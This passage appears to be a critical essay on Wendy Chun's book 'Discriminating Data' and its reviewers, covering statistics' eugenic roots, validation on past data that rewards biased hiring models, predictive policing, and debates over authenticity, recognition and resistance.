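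Louçã (2009), in *Emancipation through interaction*, takes a position between these, and it fits the evidence best: eugenics supplied the impulse and the institutions for modern statistics, which later freed itself from eugenics. Some of the impulse came from elsewhere, though. Adrien-Marie Legendre published the least-squares method of fitting a line in 1805, in a book about the orbits of comets, almost 80 years before Galton coined "eugenics". Statistical skill also didn't lead everyone to the same politics. *The Statistical Cloud of Race*, by Woodard, describes how the biologist Lancelot Hogben, who was highly skilled in statistics, opposed eugenics.

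Part of Chun's claim holds even without the history. Anyone who uses a regression line to forecast assumes that the relation between the two quantities will hold in future. For people this can easily fail, because employers, schools and laws change. But it is a weaker assumption than a belief in fixed traits, because it allows for people to change. A line fitted to children's ages and heights, for example, predicts that they will grow. The assumption is also not tied to any particular politics. If Pearson had found that children's weight rose steeply with their fathers' wages, he could have used the same arithmetic to argue for higher wages.

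### A high score for repeating the past

Developers usually validate a model by setting aside part of their past data, training the model on the rest, and counting how often its predictions match the outcomes recorded in the held-out part. This catches a model that has only memorized its examples. Chun points out that the resulting score measures "the ability of the programme to predict the past, not the future". If the past was racist and sexist, she writes in the book, models "will only be verified as correct if they make sexist and racist predictions".

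An invented example shows how this can happen. A firm sets aside its records on 200 past applicants. Model A picks only the qualified men, and Model B picks every qualified applicant.

| Applicants | Firm hired | Model A picks | Model B picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 qualified men | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 50 qualified women | 20 | 0 | 50 |
| 100 unqualified people | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Matches with the firm's decisions | – | 180 of 200 (90%) | 170 of 200 (85%) |

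Model A loses points only for the 20 women the firm hired, and Model B only for the 30 qualified women the firm turned away. So Model A, the biased model, gets the higher rating. If the developer scored both models on who was qualified, Model A would get 75% and Model B 100%.

Chun's "only" is too strong, though. If the firm had hired 30 of the 50 women, it would still have discriminated, but Model B would have scored 90% to the other model's 85%. Her worry still applies in a different form, because a third model that copied the managers' decisions exactly, including their prejudice, would score higher than both.

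The developer's mistake is using "hired" as a proxy for "qualified". Testing on the past can be sound, as one of Chun's own examples shows. *On Patterns and Proxies, or the Perils of Reconstructing the Unknown* (Chun, 2018) describes how the climatologist Michael Mann and two colleagues estimated the temperatures of past centuries from tree rings, ice cores and other natural records. They used principal component analysis, which the eugenicist Karl Pearson had invented. They matched the natural records to temperatures from 1902 to 1980, then tested the result against thermometer readings from before the twentieth century. They were literally predicting the past, and the test was sound because prejudice had not affected the readings.

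### Predictions as warnings

Chun wants people to treat biased models as they treat climate models. When a trustworthy climate model predicts two degrees of warming, she writes, "we seek to fix the world, not the model". A firm could likewise treat a model trained on sexist hiring as a warning about its own future. Chun (2015) had already argued in *On Hypo-Real Models or Global Climate Change* that climate models "become unverifiable" if they work, because people who believe them will prevent the future they predict.

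That isn't quite right, because a climate forecast gives the warming to expect from a particular path of emissions. If countries cut their emissions, researchers can rerun the old model with the actual emissions and compare the result with the measured temperatures.

A bigger weakness of the comparison is that climate models include physics, while a hiring model trained on past decisions contains only associations. Researchers can use a climate model to estimate how much a given cut in emissions would help, but a manager cannot learn from the hiring model whether anonymous applications or a different interview panel would change the result. Clayton similarly argues that a correlation between carbon dioxide and temperature would not be enough on its own to justify cutting emissions.

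Chun's related proposal, to keep biased models as evidence of past discrimination, works when an auditor has something independent to compare them with. In the invented firm, the auditor knows who was qualified, so she can already see from the records, without a model, that the firm hired all of the qualified men and two-fifths of the qualified women. Chun anticipates this, asking "For whom is global climate change or sexism news?" A model would be more useful where the bias worked through hundreds of small résumé details that no one had thought to count.

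Not every bad prediction is evidence of this kind. In a 2018 test by the American Civil Liberties Union, Amazon's face-recognition program wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with mugshots of other people. One was the civil rights leader John Lewis, and Chun thinks his misidentification sheds light on the criminalization of civil rights protesters. But it is better evidence about the program, which could confuse his face with someone else's without any record of his activism. Visible minorities made up 20% of Congress but 39% of the members misidentified, which suggests that the program performed worse on their faces.

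Others have taken the proposal beyond hiring and policing. Radical Openness' *Generative pasts of AI* describes questioning large language models to find misconceptions that come from their training data.

### When the answer comes later

Chun extends her criticism to "any learning-based system". She writes that such systems "restrict the future to the past", whether developers use nearest neighbors or neural networks. This is true of many recommendation systems, but not of every learning-based system.

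Google DeepMind's hurricane model learned from past weather, and forecasters then used it on storms that formed after its training, which makes this a prospective test. During the 2026 season, it predicted storms' paths better than the official forecasts did. The outcome is a fair test of the forecast because a forecast may persuade a town to evacuate but does not change the storm's path.

In mathematics, AI output can be checked without comparing it with past answers. Some AI systems write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The first proof of a theorem has to meet the same standard as any later one.

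Chun might answer that the same narrow logic still lies underneath. In The Good Robot interview she described neural networks as "logistic regression upon logistic regression", with a choice between A and B at every level. Logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results to get a total *z*, and converts *z* into a number between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ). The units of many early neural networks did the same, so her description of the parts is fair.

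It is misleading about the network as a whole. A single logistic regression cannot pick out the cases in which exactly one of two conditions holds. A network can do this with two units in its first layer and an output unit. One first-layer unit responds when at least one condition holds, the other responds when both hold, and the output switches on when only the "at least one" unit is active. The developer provides labels only for the final output, so the middle layers have no predefined A and B to sort cases into. Many newer networks use formulas other than the logistic one in those layers, and the final output can be a quantity, such as a storm's position, rather than a category.

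The either-or choice usually comes from the person who sets the task, and Chun's criticism on this point is good. She discusses a study in which Wang and Kosinski had a program decide which of two faces belonged to a gay person. They did not report how accurate the program was when judging a single photograph, which is much harder. If 5% of people are gay and a program labels 80% of each group correctly, then among 1,000 people it will flag 40 who are gay and 190 who are not.

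### Why people are harder to test on

Testing a model on future data does not automatically make the test fair. If the invented firm tries both models on next year's applicants and the same managers make the same kinds of decisions, Model A will again score 90%. The problem gets worse if the firm lets Model A do the hiring. The firm hires 50 qualified men, who do well, and the model seems to have made no mistakes. The 50 qualified women work elsewhere or not at all, so the firm never finds out that the model was wrong to reject them.

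A prediction can also change what happens. The Chicago police once kept a "heat list", meant to identify the 420 people in the city most likely to kill or be killed. People could be listed because they had been arrested, however long ago, with someone who later became a gun victim. Chun cites a 2016 study by researchers at RAND, an American research organization, who found that the list did not reduce homicides, but that people on it became nearly three times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. An evaluator who scored the list by later arrests would count these arrests as successes, but officers may have looked first at the people on the list.

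The list may even have created danger. Police visited Robert McDaniel, whose only conviction was for a misdemeanor, because a childhood friend had been shot. He feared that neighbors who saw the officers would take him for an informer.

An employer could settle the dispute for hiring, at some expense. It would fix two models in advance, one that best matched past decisions and one built around job requirements, and record both models' scores for every new applicant. It would then hire at random from everyone who met a minimum standard and hide the scores from the supervisors judging their work. If the model that matched past decisions also picked out the best workers, held-out validation would have been good enough for that job. If the other model did better, Chun's criticism would matter in practice. Showing the scores to a random half of the supervisors instead would reveal whether a low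 score made people do worse or only made them look worse.

Police forces cannot arrest people at random, but they can withhold a random half of a list of people from their officers. They should then count how many people in each half are shot, because hospitals record gunshot victims whether or not an officer was watching.

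## What reviewers accepted and disputed

Reviewers of *Discriminating Data* mostly accepted Chun's claims about correlation, homophily and testing. Their questions were about the book's politics, especially whether being different from other people is still a way to resist power. This dispute comes from Chun's accounts of authenticity, recognition and rebellion, which deal less with statistical methods than with the people whose behavior those methods predict.

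### Authenticity

Chun's main example of authenticity is Donald Trump, whose supporters found him genuine although he had spent years performing on the reality show *The Apprentice*. Chun argues that his 2016 campaign stuck to a script he had followed since 2004 and made his rivals look two-faced. She wants to know how offending people in public came to count as proof of being genuine, and thinks it pointless to ask whether he really was.

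Chun takes part of her answer from the critic Lionel Trilling, who held that sincere people are true to themselves in order to be true to others, while authentic people are simply true to themselves. She adds that self-branding brings in an audience, whose members feel authentic by identifying with the brand.

Platforms have a technical reason to encourage the same openness. Chun writes that designers of recommendation systems treat what users do as a better guide to their true selves than what they say, and assume that people are most truthful and predictable when agitated or distracted. Small indiscretions help because they bring a user's private and public behavior together.

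A shared account shows why consistency matters. Suppose Ana rates horror films 5 and musicals 1, and her brother does the reverse. If both use her account, each kind of film averages 3, and the averages don't show that either of them likes anything. But Ana would be just as easy to predict if she only pretended for years to love horror films, and a sincere person whose tastes kept changing would be harder to predict. Chun makes nearly the same point when she writes that these systems reduce being genuine to being consistent "without intention or design". Whether agitation makes people more predictable is a separate question, and answering it would require comparing forecasts for calm and agitated users.

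The words "without intention" also matter because if a thousand users agree to give a film one star, the service treats their ratings as an attempt to game it. Chun objects that this turns solidarity into something "disingenuous". Companies have a good reason for the rule, since some sellers buy fake reviews, but a filter that detects only coordination cannot distinguish a boycott from fraud.

David Beer, in *Book Review* (2021), calls the argument about automated authenticity "particularly novel". He is less enthusiastic about the claim that correlations help shape the behavior they predict, which he describes as an established position in critical data studies that Chun manages to "reanimate". He also stresses that she is not a fatalist. She describes users as characters, not marionettes, in a drama called "big data", so they can question their parts.

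### Recognition

Engineers spoke of pattern discrimination before they spoke of pattern recognition, and Chun thinks the older name was more accurate. She cites the philosopher Kenneth Sayre, who noted that people can recognize a written letter without being able to say how. A programmer therefore has to find features that separate that letter from the others. The most useful features discriminate best, whether or not they mean anything. In the "eigenface" method, for example, a program applies principal component analysis to photographs and describes each face by its scores on the components, instead of by features a person has chosen.

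In the mid-1990s, political theorists argued over whether movements should seek recognition for groups or redistribution of wealth and power. Chun argues that the reactionary right has since taken up recognition as a way to prevent redistribution. One of her examples is incels, men who define themselves by their failure to find sexual partners. The philosopher Charles Taylor had described the harm people suffer when others portray them in a demeaning way. In Chun's account, incels demean themselves by treating their physical features as proof that they are permanently damaged, and then claim the standing of an oppressed group.

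Recognition as identification and recognition as acknowledgment are less closely connected than one might expect from the shared word. Matching a person's face to a passport does not show them respect, and a government can acknowledge a minority without being able to identify its members. The two are linked in practice because a platform that groups users by grievance makes it easier for them to find each other and demand acknowledgment together.

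### When rebellion became mainstream

Chun uses the term "transgressive hypothesis" for the belief that individual defiance and difference are the basis of freedom. The name echoes Michel Foucault's "repressive hypothesis", the belief that modern society had silenced talk about sex. Foucault thought such talk had in fact multiplied. According to Chun, the transgressive hypothesis became mainstream after the Second World War, when people blamed Nazism and Stalinism on conformity to "the herd" and saw thinking differently as the cure.

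In *How to Destroy the World, One Solution at a Time*, Chun traces the idea in computing. Apple's "1984" advertisement showed a woman in color running to free rows of gray men from a giant screen. In 1996 John Perry Barlow, a lyricist for the Grateful Dead, told governments to leave cyberspace alone, although the US government had built its infrastructure. Silicon Valley's leaders still saw themselves as underdogs after they became rich. Chun quotes the computer scientist Jaron Lanier admitting that "we've absolutely won".

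Chun thinks power can now work through rebellion, which she calls reverse hegemony. For the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci, a ruling group achieves hegemony when other groups accept its view of the world. In Chun's reversal, a majority forms out of angry minorities, each attached to some stigma, who share only their opposition to the "mainstream". She reports that when ProPublica journalists tested Facebook's advertising system in 2017 with the category "Jew hater", it suggested adding "Second Amendment" to reach more people. The episode shows software combining unlike groups into one advertising audience, but not that those groups form a political majority.

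Beer calls reverse hegemony a "particularly telling argument", and in his newsletter post *How data discriminate* he says it could be important. But he is unsure how it fits the rest of the book, where power seems to lie in established structures. He wonders whether reverse hegemony results from those structures or helps them work. Chun's own account suggests it does both. Platforms sort people into clusters, politicians join the clusters into a coalition, and the coalition's anger gives the platforms more behavior to sort.

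### Galloway's objection

In *Big Bro*, Alexander Galloway praises Chun for engaging directly with probability, clustering and the other details of data science. He is a programmer as well as a media theorist, so his praise is informed. He objects to her politics. On his reading, Chun condemns technologists who ignore difference, condemns even more strongly those who use data to divide people into tiny groups, and then recommends a good life lived "with and in difference". He asks how anyone can tell good difference from bad.

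Galloway suspects that Chun still relies on the Apple advertisement's story of an outsider defeating a repressive norm, even though she has shown that technology companies turned difference into a weapon. She therefore has to "invent a way to resist those who were resisting normativity". He notices that she says little about the runner in the advertisement being a woman. Feminists and queer activists have also told stories of breaking free from norms, and Chun does not want to dismiss theirs along with Apple's.

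Some of Chun's language invites the objection. A call "to live freely, in difference" would not look out of place in an advertisement.

Her best reply is that the difference she recommends is not rebellion. In "The Space between Us", a short piece about the first wave of COVID-19, Chun describes neighbors as nosy, noisy people who provoke resentment and intrude even when they do nothing. Living beside them means putting up with people one may neither love nor hate. She borrows from the poet and philosopher Édouard Glissant the idea that people can relate to each other while remaining opaque. A rebel has to stand out, which gives a platform more data, while an indifferent neighbor provides little data and needs no common enemy. Chun also insists that freedom means something only if it is freedom for all, and people seeking their own escape do not meet that condition. Galloway could use these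 points to tell the two kinds of difference apart, but he would have to put them together himself.

The reply creates another problem. Chun's models for living with difference include the ambivalent white residents of Addison Terrace, who opposed mixed housing. Neighbors like these can keep the peace while leaving segregation in place. But the civil rights movements, which Chun wants to make the "ground truth" of network analysis, took sides. In the coda she writes that conflict drives democratic struggles and that people should acknowledge it without amplifying it. Readers can't tell from this advice when to put up with a neighbor and when to organize against him.

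### How much the remedies offer

Galloway finds Chun's alternatives appealing but calls them "a slim offering". He means two borrowed ideas that cover a few pages. Chun takes "potential history" from the theorist Ariella Azoulay, who looks in the past for ways of living that violence interrupted but did not completely destroy. She takes "critical fabulation" from Saidiya Hartman, a scholar of slavery who combines archival research with storytelling to imagine lives that the records reduce to numbers or property.

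A lecture Chun gave in September 2021 suggests how she would use these ideas. She traced sentiment analysis to a method meant for managing people in occupied lands, which researchers developed in the camps where the United States interned Japanese Americans. She then showed photographs of internees and asked how social media users, who "live in their spaces", might live together with them. The question may change how an engineer sees the data, but it offers no guidance on what to build.

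The five-step program, which Galloway does not discuss, is more practical, since its last step asks for different algorithms and different ways of verifying them. For example, suppose a site suggests people who share many friends with a user, and a rival design reserves some suggestions for people nearby who share none. If the developers tested both designs on existing friendships, the rival would lose, because a divided network contains few friendships of the kind it suggests. They would need another measure, such as whether the people the rival introduced were still in touch six months later.

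Bea Wohl, of the University of the Arts London, reads the remedies differently, as saying that people can make technology liberating by resisting its founding ideologies, not by trying to fix it. This reading is hard to reconcile with the fifth step, but Chun encourages it. Near the end of the book she denies that democracy needs "a call for 'new' technologies", and when someone at the 2021 lecture asked whether a better internet was possible, she answered, "We can have a better world, and then a better internet!" She probably means that new technology cannot replace political change, not that engineers should wait for it, since her research group was already developing software in 2020.

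N. Katherine Hayles (2022), in *Approximating Algorithms*, accepts both approaches. She offers seven "approximations" to a solution, ranging from eliminating bias to rethinking the symbiotic relations between humans and computational media. Some reveal the limits of others, but Hayles attributes these conflicts to differences in scope and considers all seven useful. This understates the conflict in facial recognition, where succeeding at the narrow task of making a program more accurate can make unfair policing worse.

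The wider end of Hayles's range does suit one of Chun's arguments. Chun thinks people fear an AI uprising because they treat machines as slaves, and Hayles's symbiosis offers another way to picture the relationship. But Chun is mainly concerned with how people treat each other, while Hayles uses the metaphor in *Technosymbiosis* (2023) to connect computational media with environmental crises and to challenge human-centered ideas of intelligence.

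### Responsibility and medicine

In *The Banality of Big Data*, Amanda Furiasse (2022) recommends the five steps to scholars but suggests that critical awareness may not be enough. She draws on Hannah Arendt's account of the trial of Adolf Eichmann, the Nazi official who said he had only followed orders. The court held that responsibility grows with distance from the person who uses the weapon. Furiasse asks whether people who act on a score are "just following the data", and wants a moral system to hold companies, their executives and their board members accountable for the results.

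Furiasse has found a real gap, because none of the five steps covers who should answer for a harmful prediction. Chun is wary of filling it by calling on technology leaders to wake up and take responsibility, and asks what else Silicon Valley will take "in the name of accountability". But she worries that companies will put themselves in charge, whereas Furiasse wants other people to be able to call them to account. Furiasse concedes that nobody may yet know what her moral system would look like in practice.

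Furiasse is less convincing when she extends the argument to medicine. She writes that companies now commonly study new drugs only after approval, and gives OxyContin as an example of the harm. American regulators still normally require clinical trials before they approve a drug, and in the 1960s health agencies were already collecting reports of side effects from drugs on sale. OxyContin is also a poor example of faith in data, since its maker pleaded guilty in 2007 to misbranding the drug. Chun's argument applies better to software that estimates how ill patients are from past spending on their care, because such software will rate people as healthier if they could not get care.

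Museum staff have also used the book. The Research Center for Material Culture, a Dutch museum institute, held a conversation with Chun about what her work on segregating data meant for museums' collections, given their roots in physical anthropology.

### Claims the reviewers took on trust

Wohl calls the book "more a philosophical treatise" than a study of technology, and finds some parts too specific and others too simple. Most of the reviewers treated it as a treatise, and they were careless with some of its facts. Galloway writes that eugenicists such as Galton and Pearson developed homophily as well as correlation, but Lazarsfeld and Merton introduced the term "homophily" in 1954. Wohl says that people used the early homophily studies to justify white flight and segregated housing. Chun's introduction instead describes them as studies of segregation and white flight. Beer quotes Chun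 as saying that homophily "eases conflict", but she wrote "erases". She objects that network models leave conflict out.

Furiasse is more careful on one point, noting that nobody verified Cambridge Analytica's claim to have predicted and shaped votes in 2016. But she, Beer, Galloway and Wohl all leave Chun's statistical and causal claims untested. Galloway, for instance, explains Chun's attack on "hopeful ignorance", the hope that ignoring difference will end discrimination, but does not ask when ignoring race makes a prediction worse.

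Chun's own example is COMPAS, a program that many American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its inputs include the criminal histories of friends and family, and ProPublica reported in 2016 that it incorporated race through proxies. Some data scientists replied that age and unreliable police data mattered more. In *How to Destroy the World, One Solution at a Time*, Chun answers that age at first arrest and bad police data are arguably proxies for racism, if not for race. At her lecture she added that a program that "can't see race" cannot see racism either.

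Arithmetic supports part of this. Suppose a Black man and a white man each commit four offenses a year, and the police arrest the Black man for half of his and the white man for a quarter. Their records show two arrests and one, so a race-blind program rates the Black man as twice the risk. A developer who knew both arrest rates could divide each man's arrests by the right rate (2 ÷ 1/2 and 1 ÷ 1/4) and get four offenses for each. She would need to know each man's race to choose the rate, as Chun's argument implies. But if the program's task is to predict arrests, adding race changes nothing, because the same police will again arrest one man twice and the other once. To remove the bias, the developer would also have to stop using arrests as a proxy for offenses.
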